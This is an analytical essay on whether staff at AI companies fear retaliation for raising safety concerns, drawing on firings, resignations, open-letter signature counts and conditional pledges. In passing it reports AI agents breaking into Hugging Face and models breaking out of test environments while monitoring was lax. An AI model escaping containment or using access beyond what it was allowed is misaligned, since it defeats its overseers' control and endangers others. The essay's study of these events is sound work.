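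Public statements by current employees would not settle the matter. A researcher who says under her own name that she feels free to speak may be sincere or may be protecting her job, and one who says she is too frightened to speak is still able to disclose that fear publicly. The research leader's memo came from someone still at the company, but its author was answering the accusation on behalf of management. An anonymous survey that staff trusted would be more useful, particularly if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October.

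About 10 percent of a staff of roughly 4,000 signed the July petition, which provides a rough baseline. If a similar petition now drew 100 names from a workforce of the same size, fear would be one plausible explanation, but people might also have changed their minds or thought the first petition had done enough. An equally large second petition would suggest that the firings had not stopped people from taking public positions together. It would be weak evidence about whether people still spoke privately with evaluators, which is closer to what OpenAI reportedly punished.

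Resignations would be ambiguous evidence too. A worried researcher might leave because she no longer felt able to disagree, or because she had a better offer. The people most afraid of losing unvested equity would probably stay.

Researchers' contacts with outside safety groups would be the best place to look for a change. OpenAI said it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators, but informal contact with METR can decline even while a formal contract continues. A researcher could still attend scheduled meetings but stop sending an evaluator early drafts or mentioning results that bother her. OpenAI and its partners could count these informal exchanges before and after October, allowing for the fact that contact was probably unusually heavy during the Hugging Face investigation. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings, perhaps to stay out of a personnel dispute or to protect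 a relationship it needs for its work.

The letter's claim is plausible on this evidence but not established. Two researchers whose jobs required outside contact say that OpenAI cited that contact in their exit meetings when it fired them, and their accounts give good reason for fear. Nobody has published data on what their former colleagues then stopped doing.

### Congress and the missing details

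Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, reacted within days of the first report. In an online post quoted by Nolan, he said OpenAI was apparently "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand transparency. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November.

The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, as Constantin reports.

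Casar and his colleagues had better grounds for their questions than for calling the three "apparent whistleblowers" who had shared information with an outside group. The three say they disclosed nothing confidential and were doing work their employer had approved. If so, they were ordinary employees punished for doing their jobs. If OpenAI's account is true, they may have revealed secrets that had nothing to do with a danger to the public. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thinks the law probably did not protect them in either case, because the alleged disclosures went to a private organisation.

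The lawmakers' letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered a previous letter from Casar in August. If the account is accurate, some staff were willing to speak to executives before the firings, and Congress learned of the warnings only through the press.

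OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the October letter, and individual members of Congress cannot compel one. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week the firings became public, but Nolan describes it as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, which may not cover the firings.

A lawsuit could reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and require the people who made the decision to answer questions. Korbak and his colleagues did not threaten legal action in their letter. They did not ask for compensation or their jobs back, but they did ask OpenAI to circulate the letter to staff.

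They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company said it agreed with their recommendations, but it does not appear to have published such rules. Its agreement alone does little to help a researcher decide whether to send an evaluator a graph. If OpenAI has issued detailed guidance internally, its staff may be less uncertain than outsiders suppose.

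### Evidence that would separate retaliation from discipline

Timing is often the first evidence people cite. It is weak evidence in the case of a safety team, because raising concerns is part of the job. Suppose that 80 of 100 safety staff have raised a serious concern in the past few months. If the company fires three of the 100 for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three will have raised a concern is

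(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 51%.

If only ten of the 100 had raised a concern, the same coincidence would happen less than one time in a thousand. A recent objection by an employee such as Beiermeister is therefore stronger evidence about why she was fired if few of her peers had objected to the same product.

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and his co-authors say that some were still being written. Dated copies of the policies, and of any training or messages that explained them, would help more because they would show which description is more accurate for each act. The evidence would support the researchers if OpenAI introduced or first enforced a rule after the conduct, and the company if they had acknowledged the rule in writing beforehand.

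As with Mitchell's dismissal from Google, an investigator would want to know how the company treated other people who did the same thing. In a hypothetical case, 30 employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers, and ten of them had also pressed management for limits on hard-to-monitor designs. If OpenAI fired three of the 30 at random, the chance that all three would come from those ten is about 3 percent. But the ten might also have handled more sensitive information than the other 20. A fair comparison would cover people who shared similar material under similar rules, and it would include lighter penalties, since Aschenbrenner's complaint was that the memo had turned a warning into a dismissal.

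The IT department's records should include Wang's requests to remove the access, the time she opened the message and her report to the executive. If the records match her account, and other employees kept their jobs after similar accidents, her firing would be hard to explain as ordinary discipline. Evidence that she repeatedly opened the executive's messages, or waited a long time to report the problem, would support OpenAI.

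The cases of Korbak and Balesni depend more on content. An independent lawyer or a board committee could read the surviving messages and documents under a duty of confidentiality, and ask METR and Redwood what they had received. The reviewer could then publish a finding on whether the two men had revealed secrets, while keeping the details confidential. Messages that had already disappeared would limit the review, but the other participants in those conversations could still give evidence.

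How the inquiry began also matters. OpenAI's account would be stronger if the company started by looking for the source of the 1 September article and the search led to these three researchers. The researchers' account would be stronger if managers first complained about their outside contacts or their campaign for monitorability and then looked for violations. Messages between the decision-makers could also show that both accounts are partly right, and that the company used a real violation to remove people it already found troublesome. In that case, the most useful test is whether OpenAI would have fired an employee who had broken the same rule but never pressed for more openness.

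## Researchers who resigned and spoke publicly

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon, who was 27, had worked for about three years at the two companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his first post on X had 169 million views within five days. Nobody disputes that Coxon left by choice, but OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed a few weeks later disagree about why they were dismissed.

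### What Coxon said

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior scientists tone down their language for reporters, although he had heard them admit fear in private. This comes close to accusing them of preference falsification, but he named none of them, and cautious wording is not always false. An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent would be falsifying her view if she told a reporter that the danger was remote, but not if she called the risks "serious" and left out the number.

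Some of the fear was already public. In a TIME interview, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon pointed to public statements by the companies' chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If executives are hiding anything, it is more likely to be how probable or how near they think a catastrophe is than whether they think one could happen.

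Coxon told TIME that staff at Anthropic debated these risks openly, while people at OpenAI were more guarded. He partly blamed OpenAI's frequent leaks, which made candid discussion difficult. If he is right, leaking one concern to the public can make the next one harder to raise inside the company.

Before resigning, he discussed his decision with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry was taking significant risks. He said they stayed because of a kind of fatalism, expecting the race to continue without them and thinking the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Like the professionals Milliken and her colleagues interviewed, they seem to have been held back by a sense of futility as well as any fear.

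Coxon does not appear to have described any formal complaint to Anthropic's managers or board. He may have had no misconduct to report, since he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He objected to the race itself, which he feared would eventually force even a careful company to cut corners, and a channel for reporting broken rules is poorly suited to that kind of objection.

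Coxon forfeited Anthropic shares he had not yet earned, which several headlines described less precisely as giving up his equity. This was not a clawback, and he said that anyone who leaves in the first six months forfeits their shares in the same way. It could still have been expensive, because Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

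Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics often dismiss the companies' own warnings as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he had a financial stake in one company he criticised.

### How Anthropic and its staff responded

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher there, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and said he was writing in a personal capacity. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg,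 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, meaning that one person's candour led others to reveal what they had been hiding. The replies are only weak evidence of a cascade, because Hubinger had written about these dangers publicly for years and his estimate was not extreme. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also published a warning shortly before Coxon resigned.

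Hubinger agreed but also defended his employer. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, whereas Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) points out that responsible development is a core part of Anthropic's identity. An employee who warns about AI in general is therefore repeating much of what the company tells the public. Saying publicly that Anthropic should not have released a particular model would be a harder test of an employee's candour.

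Marks also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may know more about the risks. They may also feel safer talking about them, in which case junior colleagues could be just as worried without Marks knowing. An anonymous survey comparing staff at different levels could separate these explanations.

Anthropic's official response defended its record without attacking Coxon. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." A day earlier he had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as quoted by Gizmodo.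 The two men agreed about the danger but favoured different remedies, and paddo argues that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement had no effect. Still, a nervous employee might be reassured that the chief executive did not treat a public critic as an enemy.

### Congress and the critics

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Reuters found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff (carried by BNN Bloomberg as *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, but he was already working on one, and House Republican leaders showed no urgency. The speaker of New York's city council also asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives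 of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Coxon attributed the attention mainly to timing, after several incidents in which AI models had broken out of their test environments. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year, which made them more willing to listen to a warning about AI. He also discusses what Kuran and Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is weak evidence about whether Coxon is right.

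An availability cascade changes what people believe, while a preference cascade changes only what they are willing to say. Suppose that after a famous resignation, the number of a company's staff who said under their own names that they were worried tripled. If anonymous surveys found 60 percent of staff worried both before and after the resignation, those who newly spoke up had probably been holding back. If the surveys instead found that worry rose from 30 to 60 percent, many staff had changed their minds.

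Fortune (2026) faulted Coxon for leaving an essential question unanswered and for directing his main appeal to other AI researchers, though it praised him for giving up his shares. A senior House Democrat, who would speak only anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. After Coxon's posts, some people in Washington may have found it awkward to sound relaxed about AI, so social pressure could have led people to hide doubts about the danger as well as fears of it.

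Others criticised Coxon himself. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called his posts "sanctimonious doomer posting", and Gizmodo mocked his sudden fame in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Sceptics suspected an organised campaign because The Wall Street Journal had published an interview 18 minutes before his first post. Paddo replies that this was an ordinary press arrangement and does not affect what serving employees confirmed.

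His critics also disputed how long he had worked at Anthropic. Coxon told Axios it was four months, while paddo cites a report that he joined in July and critics who put it at six weeks. Unlike the charge that he is sanctimonious, the length of his tenure is relevant to his claim about executives' private fears, because it affects what he had the chance to hear.

### Leike, Sharma and Hitzig

After resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, Jan Leike publicly criticized its safety culture. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders over its priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He did not say how much the team had asked for or received, and he did not accuse any particular executive. Before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, where he continued his work on alignment.

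Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. On 9 February 2026 he published a resignation letter that warned of danger from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises", as quoted in *Anthropic AI safety researcher says “world is in peril”*. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic, but he gave no example. Confidentiality could explain the lack of an example, but so could a mostly personal decision to leave. Sharma planned to study poetry, return to Britain and "become invisible".

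Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's stated principles but feared that it would later weaken those principles to increase revenue. OpenAI had already announced the advertisements, so Hitzig could explain her objection fully without revealing a secret. A researcher who leaves over an unreleased model or an internal test usually can't do that, so her explanation will sound vaguer even if her evidence is stronger.

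### Evidence of reputational punishment

None of these four appears to have reported the clearest forms of reputational punishment, such as an employer withdrawing an offer or a collaborator dropping a project because of what the researcher had said. Leike moved to a comparable job at a competitor. Coxon gained a large audience and an invitation to testify, and told interviewers he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, now runs the AI Futures Project, the research group Coxon named as his inspiration.

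Four cases cannot rule out a substantial risk. If one in five public critics suffered serious harm to their careers, the chance of finding no such harm among four of them would be

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

Blacklisting is easy to miss because employers rarely tell applicants why they rejected them, and a researcher who suspects it may keep quiet to avoid making it worse.

Only Leike is known to have joined another frontier developer. He had criticised OpenAI, and the rival he joined was founded by people who had left it, so his criticism may have helped him there. Coxon criticised both companies and said he was leaving the industry. Unless he applies, nobody will find out whether a laboratory would still hire him. Sharma wanted to withdraw from public life, and Hitzig's training as an economist gave her prospects outside AI companies. A better test would follow researchers who publicly criticise the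 whole industry and then apply for laboratory jobs, and compare them with equally qualified applicants who have said nothing.

Fear of such punishment is easier to document. In August 2026 an applicant described Anthropic's culture interview to Axios but asked to remain anonymous for fear of hurting future job opportunities. The interview included a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its share price, a much less sensitive subject than a flaw in a model. The success of a few famous critics may not reassure such an applicant, because most people who resign in protest will not attract the 169 million views that gave Coxon alternatives to a career at an AI lab.

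### What a resignation can show

A researcher who resigns gives up pay and access, so a resignation is good evidence that the person wanted to leave, though not always of why. It can also show that a job limited what someone felt able to say. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI risk, as Lichtenberg recounts. Even without a threat from Google, a prominent employee may hold back out of loyalty or because reporters would treat his opinion as the company's.

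A researcher who first makes a warning public when resigning may have kept quiet for years out of fear, or may have argued inside the company until it was clear that she had lost. Leike's account fits the second possibility. It is unclear whether Coxon had raised his concerns with anyone who could act on them. Emails and minutes from before he resigned could settle that question.

Counting resignations can also mislead readers about the researchers who stayed. Suppose 100 researchers at a company are worried. Forty object internally, and the other 60 say nothing. Managers act on the objections of 20, who all stay. Of the 20 whose objections failed, five resign and speak publicly, as do three of the 60 who said nothing.

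The public then hears from eight people, five of whom say they objected in vain. Only 40 percent of worried researchers spoke up internally, and managers listened half the time, but an outsider might conclude that 63 percent spoke up and that managers never listen. With different resignation rates, the errors could go in the opposite direction, so readers cannot tell from farewell statements how common silence is without information about those who stayed.

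### The colleagues who remain

When a critic resigns, the lab loses an objector, and its managers may also treat the next one differently. If several critics have resigned and gone to the press, a manager may suspect that anyone who raises a similar concern is about to do the same. The manager may then share fewer documents with researchers who object, including those who have no plans to leave. Colleagues may also start to see resignation as the only serious form of protest, which makes an ordinary objection in a meeting look half-hearted.

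The departures can also affect hiring. People who apply despite reading the public warnings will probably be less worried than the researchers they replace, so fewer objections inside the lab could partly reflect sincere agreement.

Coxon's resignation encouraged others to speak publicly, at least at first. He urged researchers at the laboratories to "call for different conditions", and two OpenAI safety employees wrote, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down. Someone who resigns publicly, unlike someone who leaves quietly, can still be an ally to colleagues who don't want to speak alone. But it is easier to agree with a famous post during a week of intense publicity than to oppose a launch months later, when reporters have lost interest and the person who spoke first no longer attends the meeting.

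## What named and anonymous signatures on open letters show

Employees who sign an open letter can warn the public as a group without resigning. If the organisers accept anonymous signatures, the list shows how many signers were willing to state a view but not to attach their names to it. Staff at AI companies have published three prominent letters of this kind since 2024. Anonymous signers made up 46 percent of all signers on the first letter and 24 percent on the third, but the two letters asked for such different things that the drop is weak evidence of reduced fear.

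### A request to employers in 2024

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
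- to let staff take concerns to those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last went furthest, because it would have excused some breaches of confidentiality. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should try it first.

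Seven of the 13 signers gave their names, and six of those had already left the companies they had worked for. The seventh, Neel Nanda, was then a researcher at Google DeepMind. All four signers who were working at OpenAI at the time signed anonymously. The Hill described the signers as coming from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but the only listed link to Anthropic was Nanda's former job there.

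People who still worked at an AI company were much more likely to hide their names. Four of the five current employees did so (80 percent), compared with two of the eight former ones (25 percent). Eleven signers were from OpenAI, two more than the first press reports counted, and six of the 11 were anonymous. If anonymity had nothing to do with still working there, the chance that all four current employees would be among those six is

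(6 × 5 × 4 × 3) / (11 × 10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 4.5%.

The signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and the pattern of named and anonymous signatures fits that. But they chose to sign a letter about retaliation, so they were probably more worried about it than their colleagues were.

The letter names no organiser other than its signers and describes no procedure for checking signatures. The group was small enough for signers to vouch for one another, but readers had to take the six anonymous signers on trust. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

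A week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members. VentureBeat presented this as the company's attempt to address safety concerns on its own terms. The signers wrote that they did not think companies' own governance was enough, so anyone at OpenAI who signed was contradicting management.

### A request to refuse the Pentagon

The second letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, appeared in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare, and the signers said the Pentagon was trying to get Google and OpenAI to allow those uses. They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together".

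When Axios published an early report, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified signatures, and allowed signers to remain anonymous. Some did, but Axios did not report how many, so the letter cannot be included in a comparison of anonymity rates.

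Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people, so its signers made up about 0.08 percent of the staff. At OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 employees, signers made up at least 0.4 percent. Most Alphabet employees have nothing to do with frontier models, which could explain the whole difference.

Agreeing to these signers' request would also have meant turning down a powerful customer. Google had dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, so its staff were asking it to restore some of those limits.

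### A request to the government

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

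The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, as Stan (2026) reported on the day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The website *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) presents the text as a statement by the signers, but Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

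Google and Meta were less supportive. Google's official account had said nothing when the Chinese technology site Huxiu covered the launch in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), although the head of Google DeepMind had recently proposed an international body that could slow the industry if necessary. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an article the same day that took nearly the opposite view. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he argued that giving everyone access to very powerful AI would protect against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

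Huxiu reported that signers had to prove where they worked, using a company email address or evidence such as a photograph of their staff badge. This makes the anonymous signatures more credible than those of 2024, but it also limits how well anonymity protects the signers. An employer may be able to identify someone who used company email to verify an anonymous signature. A badge photograph avoids the company's mail system, but the signer still has to trust the organisers with it.

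### Anonymity by company

akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved the public list and comments on the letter's first day. It had 1,134 signatures, of which 867 were named and 267 anonymous. Because anonymous signers still listed their employer, the shares can be worked out for each company:

| Company | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
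| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

At OpenAI, 272 current employees signed by name, compared with none in 2024.

Google's anonymous share was twice OpenAI's, a gap too large to be chance, given the number of signers. Google's staff might have been more cautious because the company had not endorsed the letter, but Meta's anonymous share was as low as OpenAI's even though Zuckerberg had publicly taken a contrary position. Meta had so few signers, though, that its figure could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction, and its most nervous employees may not have signed at all. Some Google staff are also bound by the non-disparagement clause that their colleagues later petitioned against, which could make them wary of signing anything, even a letter that did not criticise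 Google.

The share of staff who signed is harder to establish. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of people on LinkedIn who list each company as their employer. His figures, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, were 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8 percent), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9 percent).

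LinkedIn profiles are a rough guide to headcount. If OpenAI has only about 4,000 employees, the figure reported with its average stock pay, then nearly 9 percent of them signed, almost the same share as at Anthropic. The 1.9 percent figure for DeepMind is probably too high, because the Google signers included people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer in Google's cloud business. The Google signers made up about 0.1 percent of all Alphabet staff.

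### Why a smaller anonymous share does not prove less fear

OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 were accusing management of leaving staff unprotected, while those who signed in July 2026 were joining the company's chief scientist in a request that the company supported. In Kuran's terms, signing had gone from harming a signer's reputation to possibly improving it. An employee who was equally afraid of her managers both times could sensibly have signed the first letter anonymously and the second by name.

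The headline figures also compare different groups. Eight of the 13 signers in 2024 had left their companies, while the 2026 letter was for current employees. Among current employees, the anonymous share fell from 80 percent to 24 percent, a much larger drop than the headline drop from 46 percent. But the 80 percent is based on five people, and even the drop from 46 percent could be due to chance. If each of the 13 signers in 2024 had independently had a 24 percent chance of signing anonymously, six or more would have done so about one time in 15.

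Neither percentage includes people who were too frightened to sign. Suppose 100 people at a company agree with a letter, and 60 sign by name, 20 sign anonymously and 20 do not sign. A quarter of the signatures are anonymous. If the company then fires a critic and people stop trusting the organisers to protect them, 45 might sign the next letter by name and five anonymously, while 50 do not sign. The anonymous share falls to 10 percent even though the number of silent supporters has risen from 20 to 50.

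Following the same people from one letter to the next would avoid some of these problems. Nanda signed both by name. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed in 2024 as former OpenAI employees, signed again in 2026 as Anthropic staff. All three were already willing to speak publicly. The four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in 2024 would be more informative. If they were still there in 2026 and signed by name, they had become more willing to do so, though this might only be because the 2026 letter's request was safer to support.

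### The argument that staff are already outspoken

The July letter is the strongest evidence against the idea that fear keeps AI company staff from talking about serious risks. On the first day, 867 people signed their names to a statement that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their colleagues and their current and future employers can see who signed.

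Seventy of the signatories added comments, and some went well beyond the agreed text. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google came closest to directly criticising an employer, writing, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

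Others expressed doubts about the letter. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, warned that pacing AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". So many named signatures and such varied comments would be very hard to explain if staff at these companies were generally afraid to discuss catastrophic risk.

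Signing the letter can be read as agreement with company leaders rather than dissent. Like the Anthropic staff who later agreed with Coxon, the signers were largely repeating what their companies had already told the public. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly two months before the letter, and Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had also drawn attention to AI's potential to improve itself. Some critics quoted by Huxiu suspected that the leading companies wanted new rules because rivals' open models were catching up. If so, signing also served the employer's commercial interests.

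The letter names no product or manager and accuses no company of breaking a promise. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni signed it by name about two months before OpenAI fired them. OpenAI did not fire the great majority of the other signers, so it probably did not fire these three for signing. The firings also show that being free to sign this letter did not determine how far a researcher could safely go in other work.

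Pressure could even have encouraged people to sign. A junior employee who sees her chief executive's name on a list may think adding her own will please him. That was probably not a major influence, since not signing was normal. By Trask's figures, roughly 90 percent of Anthropic's staff had not signed on the first evening.

The mild wording makes it harder to tell what the signers privately believed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, called the statement progress but "a far cry from real candor". He suspected signers read "emerging risks" as including the end of humanity, while the public would think of ordinary security failures. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it worth accepting, because a letter with the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

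Soares may be right about some of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive", but Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. The text may have fully stated the views of someone like Hadfield but was a cautious version of Gao's, so a signature alone cannot show how much a person left out.

The signers at Meta are better evidence of independence than those at Anthropic or OpenAI because they had reason to think Zuckerberg would dislike the letter. Fifty-one of them signed under their own names on the day he published his article. They had some protection because Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had also signed, and supporting research into a slowdown does not directly contradict Zuckerberg's case for wide access.

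Letters also drew fewer signatures when their requests were less welcome to employers. More than 1,100 people signed the letter that two of the companies endorsed. The letter urging companies to resist the Pentagon had a little over 200 early signatures, and 13 people signed the one that accused companies of silencing staff. A chilling effect on criticism of one's own employer would produce this pattern, but so would differences in publicity, in how many people each organiser contacted and in how many agreed with each request.

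An anonymous survey could separate these explanations. Researchers would show every employee the same critical statement and tell some of them, chosen at random, that the chief executive had endorsed it. Each employee would then say whether she agreed with the statement and whether she would sign it by name. If the endorsement sharply raised willingness to sign but didn't change agreement, employees were probably worried about management's reaction.

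### Common knowledge and a possible cascade

Several signers hoped to show people that others shared their views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs can see that the others also want to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown and called a demonstration of broad agreement a valuable step.

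The February letter's organisers had similarly argued that the Pentagon's strategy in its negotiations with the two companies worked only if "none of us know where the others stand". Such uncertainty can lead to pluralistic ignorance.

A public list creates common knowledge more effectively than a private survey. An employee who learns from a survey that 60 percent of colleagues are worried may not know whether those colleagues have seen the result. If 272 colleagues sign a public letter by name, she can see who they are and reasonably assume that they have seen the list too. Anonymous signatures add to the total, but she cannot learn from them whether anyone on her own team would support her in a meeting.

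The published counts show little sign that the letter started a cascade after its launch. The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day. A later count on software developer Simon Willison's blog was 1,324, so about 86 percent of those signatures were there on the first day.

A cascade could have happened earlier, while the letter was circulating privately. People may have waited to sign until they saw a senior scientist's name, or enough names from their own team. To find out, the organisers would have to publish the times of the signatures and say who could see the list at each stage. If signatures from a team rose sharply after its manager signed, that would suggest influence, though the manager could have caused the same rise by emailing everyone the link and so making them aware of the letter.

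The Hugging Face break-in is another possible explanation for the speed of the response. It gave everyone a new reason to worry at the same moment, so hundreds of people could have independently decided to sign. It may also have changed people's opinions, which a preference cascade does not do. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the break-in as "a clear and undeniable warning sign", while Clyde and Klingner wrote mainly about what others would learn from the letter. The break-in and a preference cascade probably both contributed.

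Mowshowitz thought the number of signers showed that support was stronger than people had believed, but he was describing what the letter revealed to observers like him. Nobody appears to have asked employees beforehand how many of their colleagues would sign, so there is no way to know whether employees had also underestimated support.

### Conditional pledges

People who are waiting for others to go first could promise to act only if enough others make the same promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026, applied this idea to a work stoppage. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier developer made the same promise. The proposal did not specify K or N.

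Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Until then, a website would show only a running total for each company under a label such as "Org. A". Once enough had signed, the researchers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

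The advantage is clearest in the earlier example of ten worried researchers, where the thresholds were 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 and only one person spoke. Suppose each instead secretly pledges to speak if the number of colleagues who also pledge meets her threshold. Once all ten have pledged, each has nine colleagues with her, which is enough even for the most cautious, so all ten names appear at once.

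One refusal can still make others drop out of the pledge. If the researcher with threshold 5 will not sign on any terms, the other nine would have only eight fellow signers each, so the one who needs nine drops out. That leaves too few for the one who needs eight, and then for those who need seven and six. The remaining five have four fellow signers each, which is enough for all of them. That is still more critics than the one who spoke without a pledge.

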